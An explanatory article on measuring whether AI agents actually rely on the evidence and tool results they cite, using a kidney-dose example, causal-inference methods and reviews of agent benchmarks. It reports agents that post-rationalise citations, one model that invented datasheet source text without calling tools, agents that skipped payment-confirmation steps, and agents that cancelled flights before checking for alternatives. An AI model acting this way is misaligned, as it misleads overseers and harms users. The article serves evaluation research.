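# Workflow fidelity: testing whether an AI agent's evidence and tool results shape its decisions

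## What workflow fidelity is, and why a correct answer does not show it

Workflow fidelity is the degree to which the evidence an AI agent cites and the tool results it obtains contribute to its decision. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out steps, such as searches and calculations, before it answers or acts. The term comes from a review of medical agents, *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* by Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026), which suggested checking this contribution alongside accuracy and interpretability. A correct answer does not show the contribution, because an agent can look up a guideline, run a calculator, cite both and give the right recommendation even if neither affected it. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure workflow fidelity, and most of the relevant evidence comes from studies that use other names for the same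 question.

### One recommendation, three histories

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent what dose of a drug to give an elderly patient. The kidneys clear this drug from the body, so patients with poor kidney function need less of it. The agent enters the patient's details into a kidney-function calculator and gets a result of 28. It then retrieves the prescribing guideline, which sets a lower dose for any result under 30. The agent correctly recommends the lower dose, reports the 28 and cites the guideline.

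The agent may have used both pieces of evidence to reach the answer, comparing the calculator's result of 28 with the guideline's threshold and choosing the dose accordingly. In that case, it would have chosen the standard dose if the calculator had returned 85.

The agent may also have settled on the lower dose before the calculator ran, because the patient's notes mention advanced kidney disease and the model's training text repeatedly linked this drug with that disease. It would then have attached a fitting citation afterwards. Researchers call this post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes it in systems that search documents before answering, where the model writes its answer and then cites whatever passage looks close enough.

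The agent may also have followed a default, such as recommending the lower dose for every patient over eighty, and this patient happened to need it. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful agents, covers a similar case in its labelling rules. An agent counts as unfaithful if it could not read the file it needed and returns a default-looking number such as 0 as if it had computed it from that file. An agent that says it fell back on general knowledge or assumptions counts as honest. By that standard, the agent in the dose example would be at fault for presenting the calculator and the guideline as the basis for its choice, but not for using a default that it disclosed.

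*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes how the calculator's result usually reaches the language model. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies the inputs. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the calculator and inserts the result into the text that the model reads before its next step. Retrieval works the same way, except that it returns a passage from a document. The cycle repeats until the model gives its answer.

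The harness guarantees that the tool's result is in the model's input, but not that the model uses it. The 28 is only a few characters in a long input that also contains the doctor's question and the patient's notes. The model's recommendation could depend on any part of that input and on anything the model learned in training.

The harness usually keeps a trace of the run, which records the messages, tool calls, results and final decision in order. Traces can expose failures that checking the answer can miss. Ye and Lin (2026) describe one in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, from when they were qualifying models at the chipmaker Infineon for a service that extracts values from component datasheets. One model gave the right value for every claim without opening the datasheet. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had blocked the token that begins a tool call, and the model filled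 in the form without the datasheet and invented the source text. The run passed the standard check, which compares the extracted value with the datasheet. A person reading the trace noticed that it contained no tool calls.

In the dose example, a trace would be less help because all three histories leave the same one: a calculator call, the number 28, a guideline passage and a recommendation. Ye and Lin acknowledge this limit in the detector they later built. It looks for missing tool calls, and they describe its rules as checking whether certain tools were present in a run, regardless of the role those tools played.

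### Accuracy, support, reliance and plausibility

An agent's answer can be "well grounded" in several senses, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Accuracy is whether the answer is right. To check the accuracy of a recommended dose, an evaluator compares it with a reference answer or asks a panel of specialists. Most agent benchmarks report accuracy or something close to it, such as whether the agent completed its task. *MedHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark for healthcare agents, adds seven process measures to its success score on the grounds that success does not show which conditions produced the result.

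The guideline supports the recommendation that cites it if, assuming the guideline is true, it backs that recommendation. Anyone with both texts can check this without knowing how the agent works. Support and accuracy often differ. Ahn summarises a study by Ferber and colleagues that tested an agent for cancer treatment decisions on 20 fictional patients. Of the agent's 245 response units, 223 (91.0%) were clinically correct, but only 194 of its 257 references (75.5%) matched the statements that cited them.

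Reliance is causal, meaning that the agent relied on the calculator if its decision would tend to differ had the calculator returned something different. Measuring reliance requires a more careful definition than this one. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish support from reliance in citations, calling them "citation correctness" and "citation faithfulness". A "correct" citation in their sense can still accompany a wrong answer. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Reliance also comes in degrees and has to be judged separately for each item. An agent might depend heavily on the calculator and not at all on the guideline, because it learned the threshold of 30 in training.

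An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it. "Creatinine clearance 28, dose reduced per guideline" will satisfy most doctors, because a careful colleague would have justified the same choice that way.

The three histories behind the lower dose score the same on accuracy, support and plausibility. They differ only in reliance, which is what workflow fidelity describes.

An agent that relies on its evidence can still make a bad decision. If somebody enters the patient's weight in pounds where the calculator expects kilograms, an agent that follows the result will recommend the wrong dose, while the agent that is always cautious gets it right. High workflow fidelity means that the evidence shaped the decision, but the evidence may still be unreliable. This is one reason the proposal was to measure workflow fidelity alongside accuracy and not in place of it.

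### Where the proposal comes from

Collaco and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic conducted a scoping review, which maps what a literature contains without pooling its results. In November 2025 they searched four databases for papers on healthcare agents with some means of explaining their output. The search returned 1,102 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 1,042, read 72 in full and kept nine. The most common reason for excluding a paper after full reading was that its system lacked the features of an agent (27 papers). Another 17 had no explanation feature or described it unclearly.

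The reviewers covered only nine systems, all at an early stage. Five were proofs of concept, and four had been validated on existing datasets. None of the studies reported prospective deployment, meaning use in live care with patients as they arrive. The reviewers also did not independently check the studies' claims about performance and trustworthiness.

All nine systems explained their output in text, typically as a step-by-step account of the reasoning, and most added links to retrieved guidelines, papers or database entries. Only two used feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. So the usual explanation from a medical agent looked much like the one in the dose example, with some reasoning and a citation.

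Collaco and colleagues class most of these explanations as "intrinsic" because the system produces them as it works rather than adding them at the end. This label describes timing and design. It does not show that the system relied on the explanation, since a line of reasoning can come before the recommendation and still have no effect on it. The reviewers also warn against assuming that visible reasoning accurately reflects what caused the decision. One of the nine systems, a psychiatric screening system called DSM5AgentFlow, ties a simulated patient's replies to the official diagnostic criteria and cites the relevant passages. Collaco and colleagues note that nobody had formally validated those rationales against the process that produced the diagnosis.

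They make the proposal in one sentence of their discussion, suggesting that methods for evaluating older kinds of medical AI may not carry over to agents, and that agents may benefit from assessments of workflow fidelity, "such as verifying whether cited evidence and tool outputs meaningfully contribute to decisions". The sentence comes with no protocol or validated measure, and it leaves open what would count as a meaningful contribution, how large it should be, and how an evaluator would verify it. Elsewhere in the discussion they call for systems that link each citation to a specific passage, preserve tool outputs exactly, and log intermediate states and their dependencies. This is good record-keeping, and a test of reliance would need it, but even a complete log of the dose example would fit all three histories.

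The reference attached to the proposal appears to be *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine* by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2025), a systematic review of 20 studies that compared medical agents with their underlying language models. Every agent was more accurate than its baseline, and the median gain among single agents with tools was 53 percentage points. The abstract mentions no test of whether particular evidence shaped particular decisions.

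Those accuracy gains are some evidence of influence. If a model gets far more answers right once it has a calculator, the calculator's results probably shaped many of those answers. Ahn cites an example from Goodell and colleagues, who gave agents task-specific calculators for clinical calculations. Wrong responses fell from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for those built on LLaMA. Drops that large make it implausible that the agents ignored their tools. But the inference applies only to the answers as a whole. It cannot identify the runs in which the agent would have given the same answer anyway, and it does not show whether the guideline that the agent cited next to the calculator's result had any influence.

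Other researchers use the term "workflow fidelity" differently. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) uses it to mean how closely an agent follows an expected sequence of steps. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the share of recorded app workflows that a simulated copy of the app reproduces faithfully.

### Whether correct answers are enough

The patient in the example gets the right dose whichever history is true, so it is reasonable to doubt that the history matters. Experienced doctors often know the dose before they open the guideline, and nobody thinks worse of their prescriptions. Evaluations that require a particular route can also penalise good work. In a January 2026 post on its engineering blog, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a model that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for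 the user. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, includes evidence and process checks in the definition of success only for workflows that need them.

The objection seems right for a single question whose answer someone can check independently. It is much weaker when the agent will also handle cases that nobody has checked, because then its past answers matter mainly as a guide to its future ones.

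The next patient is also over eighty but has healthy kidneys and a calculator result of 85. An agent that used the calculator for the previous patient will now recommend the standard dose. An agent that defaults to the lower dose for elderly patients will recommend that again, and the patient may get too little of the drug for it to work. Similarly, if the guideline's threshold changes from 30 to 45, an agent working from memory will still recommend the standard dose for a patient with a result of 38, possibly while citing the new guideline.

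A better test set would catch some of these failures. If it includes elderly patients with healthy kidneys, the agent's default will produce wrong answers. But a case can reveal the failure only when habit and evidence lead to different doses, and a test written under the old guideline has no cases that show whether the agent follows the revised one. Building such cases by changing the evidence and checking whether the decision changes is already close to measuring reliance.

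Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training agents to be accurate also makes them rely on their sources. On four question-answering datasets, they compared three search agents, trained by reinforcement learning to get answers right, with the model from which all three had started. The agents post-rationalized at about the same rate as the original model, and one did slightly worse. These results give no reason to expect that training for accuracy will also produce reliance on sources. However, the experiment ran on free-tier computing, which probably limited the size of the models, so the largest systems may behave differently.

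Some organisations already require correct procedure as well as correct results, for reasons unrelated to language models. *AgentOrch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out company procedures, gives the example of a payment that needs prior approval. An agent that pays first and gets the approval later can reach the correct final state and still break compliance or audit rules. Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of lapse in a payment system run on 18 models. Ten of them sometimes skipped the step that asks the user to confirm a purchase, and four of those ten still had success scores of 100%. The lapses were rarer than the paper's phrase "systematically skip" might suggest. For GPT-4.1, the reported scores imply about four or five runs out of 1,250, though even a rare lapse can matter a good deal when the skipped step is consent to a payment.

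An agent can follow a procedure in this way without relying on the results. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports a "grounded" success rate that counts a correct answer only if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for its procedure. This excludes correct answers from agents that skipped most of the expected calls, but it would still count one from an agent that called the kidney calculator as instructed and ignored the result.

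Reliance also matters for the person reading the answer. The doctor sees the 28 and the guideline, confirms both and approves the dose. Her check is sound for this patient because she has redone the reasoning herself. But after fifty such answers she may reasonably conclude that the agent works by applying the guideline to the calculator's result, and start checking only the calculator's inputs. If the agent actually follows a default, she is then checking for the wrong error. Wallat and colleagues call the likely result misplaced trust. Ahn cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which those with more confidence in AI reported doing less critical thinking when they used it. The survey relies on self-report and shows only an association. But a familiar calculation and a genuine guideline build this kind of confidence whether or not the agent used them.

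## What it means for evidence to shape a decision

The trace of a run cannot show whether the agent relied on the calculator, because that depends on what the agent would have decided in runs that never took place. Wallat and colleagues face the same problem with citations. They call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal impact on it. They acknowledge that this definition is abstract and that it is hard to devise a single sufficient test for it. Research on causation provides a more exact definition, in which an evaluator changes the evidence and compares the resulting decisions.

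### Observing evidence and setting it

Suppose a hospital's records show that the agent recommended the lower dose for nearly every patient with a calculator result under 30. The agent may still have ignored the results. Patients with low results usually also have kidney disease in their notes, and the agent could have made the same recommendations from the notes alone.

Judea Pearl developed a notation for separating these possibilities. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a barometer. A person can learn something about whether a storm is coming by observing a certain reading, but not by forcing the barometer to that reading. Pearl writes the probability of a storm as P(storm | reading = x) when the reading is observed and P(storm | do(reading = x)) when it is forced.

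Pearl treats a system as a collection of mechanisms, each of which sets one variable from its causes and a random disturbance. The operation do(X = x) replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves the others unchanged. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) defines the probability of an outcome under do(X = x) as its ordinary probability in the altered system. In the dose example, the calculator normally computes its result from the patient's details. To carry out do(result = 85), the evaluator has the harness replace the calculator's output with 85. The model, the doctor's question and the patient's notes stay the same.

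Reliance can then be defined as a difference between two probabilities:

P(decision | do(E = e)) − P(decision | do(E = e′))

Here E is the piece of evidence, e is the version the agent received, and e′ is an alternative. A value near zero means that switching between the two versions barely changes how often the agent reaches the decision. The value also depends on which alternative the evaluator chooses. Changing the result from 28 to 85 should affect the dose, but changing it from 28 to 27 should not, because both are under the guideline's threshold of 30. A figure for reliance therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the alternative.

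The definition uses probabilities because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different decisions. Before evaluators attribute a changed decision to the evidence, they need to know how often the decision changes when they repeat the task with nothing altered. This rate is the rerun baseline.

Suppose an evaluator runs the dose task 20 times in each of three conditions (all the numbers are invented). The agent recommends the lower dose in 18 runs when the result is 28, in 17 runs when the result is withheld, and in 3 runs when the result is 85. The effect of the result of 28 is 18/20 − 3/20 = 0.75 compared with a result of 85, and 18/20 − 17/20 = 0.05 compared with no result.

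If the agent has a 0.9 chance of recommending the lower dose in each run with a result of 28, two such runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. So if an evaluator runs the agent once with 28 and once with 85 and sees the dose change, that one change is weak evidence, because the dose would also change almost one time in five if both runs used 28. With many runs, the evaluator can compare the rate of disagreement with this baseline of 0.18. A run with 28 and a run with 85 disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, which is far above it. A run with 28 and a run with the result withheld disagree with probability 0.22, and 20 runs per condition are too few to distinguish that from 0.18.

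### Withholding and substitution

In the example, withholding the result has almost no effect, but substituting a different result has a large effect. These findings are compatible because the two interventions test different things.

Withholding the calculator's result tests whether the agent needed it to reach the decision, given everything else it had. In most runs, the agent still chose the lower dose without the result, because the patient's notes mention advanced kidney disease. Substituting a result that points to a different dose tests whether the agent would follow it, and here it usually did. An evaluator who only withheld the result would have wrongly concluded that the agent was ignoring its calculator.

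Withholding a result can also mislead in the other direction, because the agent may be responding to the failed call itself. If the calculator returns an error, the agent may refer the case to a pharmacist or choose whichever dose seems safer, and it might have done the same whatever number was missing. An agent that checked only whether the calculator had run, and ignored the number it returned, could show a large effect when the result is withheld and no effect when a different number is substituted. How the evaluator withholds the result also matters, since an error message, an empty reply and a missing tool may each prompt different behaviour.

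*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) also tests removal and replacement separately, in systems that retrieve passages once and then answer. Both operations substantially reduced correctness on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. However, the replacement passage covers the same topic without supporting the answer or pointing to a different one, so the test is closer to withholding evidence and adding a distraction than to substitution as used here.

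Substitution can create contradictions, because one piece of evidence is usually connected to others. The calculator uses the patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the evaluator changes only the result to 85, the notes will still show high creatinine and advanced kidney disease. Pearl's do-operation has this consequence because it sets a variable without changing its causes. The difference in probabilities still has a clear meaning, but it now describes how the agent resolves a conflict between the calculator and the notes. If the agent keeps to the lower dose, it may have ignored the 85, or it may have realised that 85 could not be right for this patient.

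To find out how the agent treats an ordinary result, the evaluator has to change the creatinine level, the earlier kidney tests and the diagnosis so that they fit a result of 85. The 3 runs out of 20 in the example should come from notes revised in this way. But the agent could then be following the revised notes and ignoring the calculator. A fourth condition, with the revised notes and no calculator result, can test for this. If the agent recommends the lower dose in 4 of 20 such runs (again an invented number), the notes account for nearly all of the change. If it does so in 14, most of the change depends on the calculator.

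### Two documents that each suffice

Suppose the hospital's drug handbook repeats the guideline's threshold, and the agent retrieves both documents. Removing either one doesn't change the decision, because the other still provides the threshold. Testing one document at a time would therefore suggest that the agent used neither, even though removing both could reverse the decision.

Let v be the probability that the agent chooses the lower dose when it has a given set of documents, and let A be the guideline and B the handbook. With invented values, v(none) = 0.1 and v(A) = v(B) = v(A,B) = 0.9. Together the documents raise the probability by 0.8, but removing only one of them doesn't change it.

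The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the contributors, gives each document a share. The evaluator considers every order in which the documents could be added one at a time, and averages how much each document raises v when added. Whichever of the guideline and the handbook comes first adds 0.8, and the other adds 0. Each document's share is therefore (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the two shares add up to the joint effect of 0.8. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses the same rule to divide credit among the components that search for documents.

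The shares do not show how the documents work together. If the agent needed both documents, perhaps because one gives the threshold and the other the reduced dose, each share would again be 0.4.

| | Either document suffices | Both documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v(A) and v(B) | 0.9 each | 0.1 each |
| v(A,B) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drop when A alone is missing | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley share of A | 0.4 | 0.4 |

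For this reason, *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* also reports a measure of interaction, which is positive when two components duplicate each other and negative when they contribute something only in combination. For two documents, an evaluator can report all four values of v. Jain and Vedam made a similar comparison on questions with two supporting passages and found that removing both did far more harm than removing either one. If the model had strictly needed both passages, removing one would have done as much harm as removing both. Their result suggests that the model could often answer using one passage and whatever it already knew or could guess.

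Duplicated evidence is common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched long reports, financial filings and papers for facts that appear more than once, such as a chart value that the text repeats. In a test sample of 154 benchmark questions, 19.5% depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark marks as its source. In a pooled sample that included earlier questions, the share for financial reports was 14 of 26.

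Yuan and colleagues then hid the evidence from four models, using questions whose supporting facts appeared in more than one place. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images of pages, kept 86% of its previously correct answers when the researchers covered only the marked source, and 31% when they covered every copy they had found. Across the four models, between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the marked source but became wrong when they covered every copy. A test that covered only the marked source would have missed that these answers depended on the evidence.

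The experiment used only 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model, all chosen because copies existed, so the percentages do not apply to documents in general. Two models failed a validity check because they still answered too many questions after losing what seemed to be the only source. In most of those cases, the fact was still visible somewhere on the pages. Such missed copies would make the reported effect too small, so the main finding probably holds.

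The same team tried ContextCite, a method that removes random parts of the input and estimates how much each part contributed. A passage with copies received about a third as much credit as a passage without copies, while all the copies together received about as much as a single unduplicated passage. As with the Shapley shares, a low score for one passage may mean only that another passage contains the same fact.

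### The cause of a single decision

Shapley shares describe what the agent would do with different sets of documents. They do not show which document led to the lower dose in a particular run, which an investigator may want to know after something goes wrong. Philosophers and computer scientists study this question as "actual causation", the causation of particular events, and distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

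In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) discuss a forest fire with the same structure as the guideline and the handbook. Two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would have burned the whole forest. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. By that test, neither arsonist caused the fire, since the other's match would still have burned the forest.

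Halpern and Pearl relax this test. An event can count as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, in which the analyst sets other parts of the situation to values they did not actually have. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second match is also a cause.

The full definition has three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, the outcome must depend on the cause under some contingency, and that contingency must not change the outcome while the cause is in place. Third, the cause must include nothing unnecessary, which rules out "dropping a match and sneezing". By this definition, the guideline and the handbook are each a cause of the lower dose. To check the guideline, an evaluator can withhold the handbook throughout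 and test whether the decision then depends on the guideline.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rule by letting analysts hold other parts of the situation only at their actual values. Both matches fell, so an analyst testing one match cannot suppose that the other didn't fall, and neither match counts as a cause by itself. The two matches together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both matches, each would have been a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore distinguishes the two columns of the table, which Shapley shares cannot do.

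Halpern also discusses a case in which one potential cause acts before the other. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Under each version of the definition, Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's is not, but only if the model includes whose rock hit the bottle. If the model contains only the two throws and the shattered bottle, nothing in it distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's.

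The order of events in a trace can sometimes rule out a source. If the agent opened the guideline, stated the dose and only then opened the handbook, the handbook came too late to affect that dose. But if both passages arrived in the same input, the trace doesn't show which one the agent used. Removing passages will not settle it either. Yuan and colleagues note that when two regions of a document state the same fact, masking either or both cannot reveal which one the model used.

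Halpern and Pearl accept that every verdict depends on the model chosen to describe the situation. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model is better. Researchers also disagree about how to define actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and considers twelve formal definitions. For most evaluations, it is enough to know how the agent tends to behave. Evaluators can learn this by testing the documents separately and together, without choosing among the twelve definitions.

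### Evidence the agent already knew or can replace

What a model learned in training can act as the second document. If the agent already knows the threshold of 30, it will apply that threshold with or without the guideline. In the earlier notation, v(none) is already 0.9 and the guideline's share is zero. The evaluator cannot solve this by removing both sources, because there is no simple way to withhold what the model learned.

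In this case, the evaluator can still test whether the guideline shapes the decision by replacing it with a revised version that has a threshold of 20, so that a patient with a result of 28 should now receive the standard dose. An agent that checks its memory against the guideline will switch to the standard dose, while one that cites the guideline without using it will not. Both agents behave the same way when the evaluator withholds the guideline, but only the first can be trusted to follow the next revision.

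Evidence that confirms a decision may still affect something else, such as the agent's confidence. When Jain and Vedam gave a model a second copy of a passage it already had, most answers stayed correct, but the gap between its stated confidence and its correctness changed measurably. This could matter in a hospital if the agent refers uncertain cases to a pharmacist. A guideline that makes the agent more confident without changing the dose could determine whether a person checks the case. An evaluator who records only the dose would miss this effect.

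Jain and Vedam also compare runs using a "trace divergence" score. They report that removing a passage often produced a large divergence even when the answer stayed the same. Half of the score depends on which passages the model reports using. Removing a passage that it had reported using therefore raises the score automatically, so a high score is weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed in any other way.

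Agents can also compensate for missing evidence during the run. Suppose the agent does not know the threshold and the evaluator withholds the guideline. The agent searches again, finds the hospital handbook and recommends the same dose. This compensation can completely hide the agent's reliance on the guideline.

The distinction between total and direct effects helps here. Pearl (2013) explains it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect includes whatever the aspirin does, while its direct effect is what remains when the researcher holds aspirin use fixed.

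In the agent's case, the second search corresponds to the aspirin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent recommends the lower dose in 18 of 20 runs with the guideline, in 17 of 20 with the guideline withheld, and in 5 of 20 with the guideline withheld and further searches blocked. The total effect of the guideline is 18/20 − 17/20 = 0.05, and the direct effect is 18/20 − 5/20 = 0.65.

The size of a direct effect depends on the value at which the evaluator fixes the other variable. If the evaluator supplied the handbook in every run, the direct effect of the guideline might fall to nearly zero. Pearl calls a direct effect "controlled" when the researcher chooses the fixed value, and "natural" when the variable keeps the value it would have had in the reference condition. The original run had no second search, so blocking that search gives the natural direct effect. This effect is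 hard to estimate in medicine because researchers would have to observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. But an evaluator can restart an agent from the same recorded point as often as necessary, although blocking its searches may change its behavior.

The hospital needs the total effect if it is worried about the guideline service going offline, and the direct effect if it wants to know whether the agent worked from the guideline it cited. The total effect shows that the agent would usually cope without the service. Wallat and colleagues allow for the same possibility in citations. When somebody alters the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful system may change its statement, but it may instead turn to other evidence or to its memory, so an unchanged answer is not enough to show that the citation was unfaithful.

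If the agent compensates by running a second search, the trace will show it, but some kinds of compensation leave no record. If the calculator fails, the agent may estimate kidney function itself from the creatinine level in the notes. The harness cannot block that calculation, so the evaluator would have to remove the creatinine level too, and would then be testing the effect of both pieces of evidence together.

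### Whether more reliance is better

If a larger effect of tool results on decisions earned a higher score, an agent that copies every result would score highest, even if it copied results based on a patient's weight entered in the wrong units. Experiments with planted errors can measure how often agents adopt faulty results, but the scoring problem exists however rare the behaviour is.

Filtering evidence for relevance can still let faulty evidence through. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026), a paper on medical agents that use tools, observes that faulty tool outputs are typically relevant. Its example is the cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the optic nerve used in glaucoma screening. An incorrect ratio is still highly relevant to the diagnosis, so an agent that checks only for relevance will accept it.

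A test that rewards only sensitivity can penalise an agent for catching an error. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applies Pearl's do-operation to an agent's written reasoning. It reverses the logic of an early step, lets the agent continue, and counts a violation if the final answer stays nearly the same. The violation rate was 96% for scientific questions and 20% for mathematical ones. In one case, the agent had to start from a premise denying that humans cause global warming and still reached almost the same answer, which counts as a violation under this method.

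Khanzadeh's experiment suggests that the answers to factual questions rarely depended on the altered step, and Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning is largely theatre. But the paper also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer, which Khanzadeh describes as "beneficial for accuracy" and "catastrophic" for faithfulness. An agent that reads a false premise and rejects it has responded well to the premise, but the score does not distinguish it from an agent that never took the premise into account. The exact rates should also be treated with caution, because the paper describes a set of 500 queries but reports its overall rate from 30 reasoning traces.

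The goal should therefore be for the agent to respond appropriately to evidence. If the patient's notes and the calculator both indicate healthy kidneys, the agent should switch to the standard dose. If the calculator returns 85 for a patient whose notes show severe kidney disease, the agent should question the result and not act on it until someone resolves the conflict. If only the layout of the guideline changes, the agent should keep the dose the same.

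Whether the agent acted appropriately depends on the information available to it. If nothing in the notes suggested that the calculator was wrong, following its result was reasonable, and the fault lies with the tool or whoever entered the data. An evaluator who plants errors has to decide in advance which ones a careful agent could detect. This requires clinical judgement, and specialists may disagree.

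This dependence on judgement is a good reason to keep workflow fidelity purely descriptive, so that it records how far the evidence affected the decision and leaves open whether it should have. An evaluator could then measure fidelity without a reference answer, and an investigator could find out what led to a harmful dose before anyone assigned blame. Workflow fidelity was also meant to measure something that accuracy doesn't. If evaluators count reliance on evidence only when it leads to the right decision, the two measures begin to overlap, and correct answers could again hide an agent's bad habits.

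The descriptive view is right about the measurement, but a hospital choosing between agents still needs to know which pattern of reliance to prefer. Evaluators can keep the measurement descriptive and still help the hospital choose by reporting reliance separately for sound evidence and for evidence that a careful agent should have doubted. Suppose a calculator's result has an effect of 0.75 on the decisions of two agents when it fits the patient's notes. When the notes plainly contradict the result, the effect is still 0.70 for the first agent but only 0.05 for the second. The hospital should choose the second agent, and it can tell this from purely descriptive figures.

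## Audits of recorded runs: what the agent had seen before it decided

To measure reliance, an evaluator has to run the agent again with different evidence. An organisation that already uses agents may have only the traces of past runs, but an auditor can still use them to determine whether the agent had obtained the evidence before it decided. If the guideline passage in the dose example does not appear in the trace before the recommendation, the agent did not work from that passage, even if it cited it. The agent may have remembered the threshold of 30 correctly, but it did not check the number against the passage.

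### How a trace audit works

The auditor starts with the action and lists the facts it requires. For the lower dose, these are a kidney-function result and the guideline's threshold. The auditor then specifies that the result must come from a recent test of this patient and the threshold from the current guideline. Finally, the auditor searches the trace before the action for an observation that establishes each fact. If any of these observations is missing, the action was unsupported, even if the dose was right.

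It is important to tie facts to the right patient or record because two records can contain the same value. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. Before refunding it, the agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is still refundable, and how much it was. If the agent looks up a different charge, C1, and reads $49.99, it has not established the amount of C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. They write the rule as:

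Supported(a) ⇔ every requirement r in R(a) is established before a

Here a is an action that changes something outside the conversation, such as issuing a refund or sending a document, and R(a) is the list of facts the action requires.

An audit needs to check what the agent had seen before it acted, because agents sometimes discover a problem only afterwards. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where one version in each pair contained a reason not to act. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement, and then reported that the rebooking had failed. Someone who read only the final message might mistake this for caution. Liu and colleagues therefore combine a language model's judgement of the message with a check of the trace for an irreversible step, such as the cancellation.

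### SafeActBench

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeActBench, around this rule. Its 656 invented cases cover six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 static cases, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to investigate with tools. It should then take no action in 175 of these cases, one action in 131, and several connected actions in 264.

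The agent sees the task and the tools but not the list of required facts. During the run, an "evidence ledger" records each fact the agent observes, the tool call that returned it, and the record it describes. A fixed program then replays the run and checks whether the agent had the required facts in time, used the right tool on the right target, and passed the results of earlier actions to later ones. No language model takes part in the scoring. A case counts as an exact success only if every condition holds.

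The list of required facts is the weak point of any such audit, because a careful agent will fail if the list leaves out a legitimate way of learning something. Lin and colleagues had two annotators work out the requirements for 120 cases without seeing the official lists. Before discussing their differences, the annotators agreed on whether the action was supported in 95.8% of cases, and on whether a particular requirement had been established 86.7% of the time. Reviewers then judged 300 actions from model runs and disagreed with the program on only five. An early version of the program had rejected four valid runs because it mishandled dates, but the team fixed the error before the main evaluation. The program therefore seems to apply its rules reliably. It is less certain that an outside professional would require the same facts, because the annotators and reviewers belonged to the research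 team.

The main evaluation covered five models, each in two harnesses, with three runs per case. One harness was associated with the model, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5, and the other was a shared harness built in the evaluation framework Inspect AI. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest exact success rate, at 67.2%, and GLM-5.2 in ZCode had the lowest, at 37.7%.

Five of the ten configurations scored above 96% on the static judgments but between 32.1% and 61.1% on tasks that required one action. These agents may recognise a justified action but fail to gather the evidence for it. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving three configurations the same 100 cases in both forms. The agents scored 95–99% when they received the evidence and a proposed action, and 28–52% when they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves.

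That comparison still changes two things at once, and every proposed action in it was valid. A further control used equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer, and gave agents the proposed action in both forms, so the main difference was who gathered the evidence. The static form's advantage fell to about 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and to 13 points for GLM-5.2 in ZCode. GLM-5.2 in the shared harness did 10 points better when it gathered the evidence itself, although 23 badly formatted answers lowered its static score. Gathering evidence seems to make most agents somewhat less accurate, but much of the larger gap probably comes from having to construct the action and from the stricter scoring.

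The timing of actions is more informative about how agents use evidence. In single-action runs where the agent tried to act, it first did so before completing the required investigation 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the configuration. When agents completed the investigation before acting, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the tenth succeeded 83% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that single-action failures often arise before the action. This is plausible, but agents may also be more likely to complete the investigation in simpler cases, so making them complete it in harder ones might not produce the same success rate.

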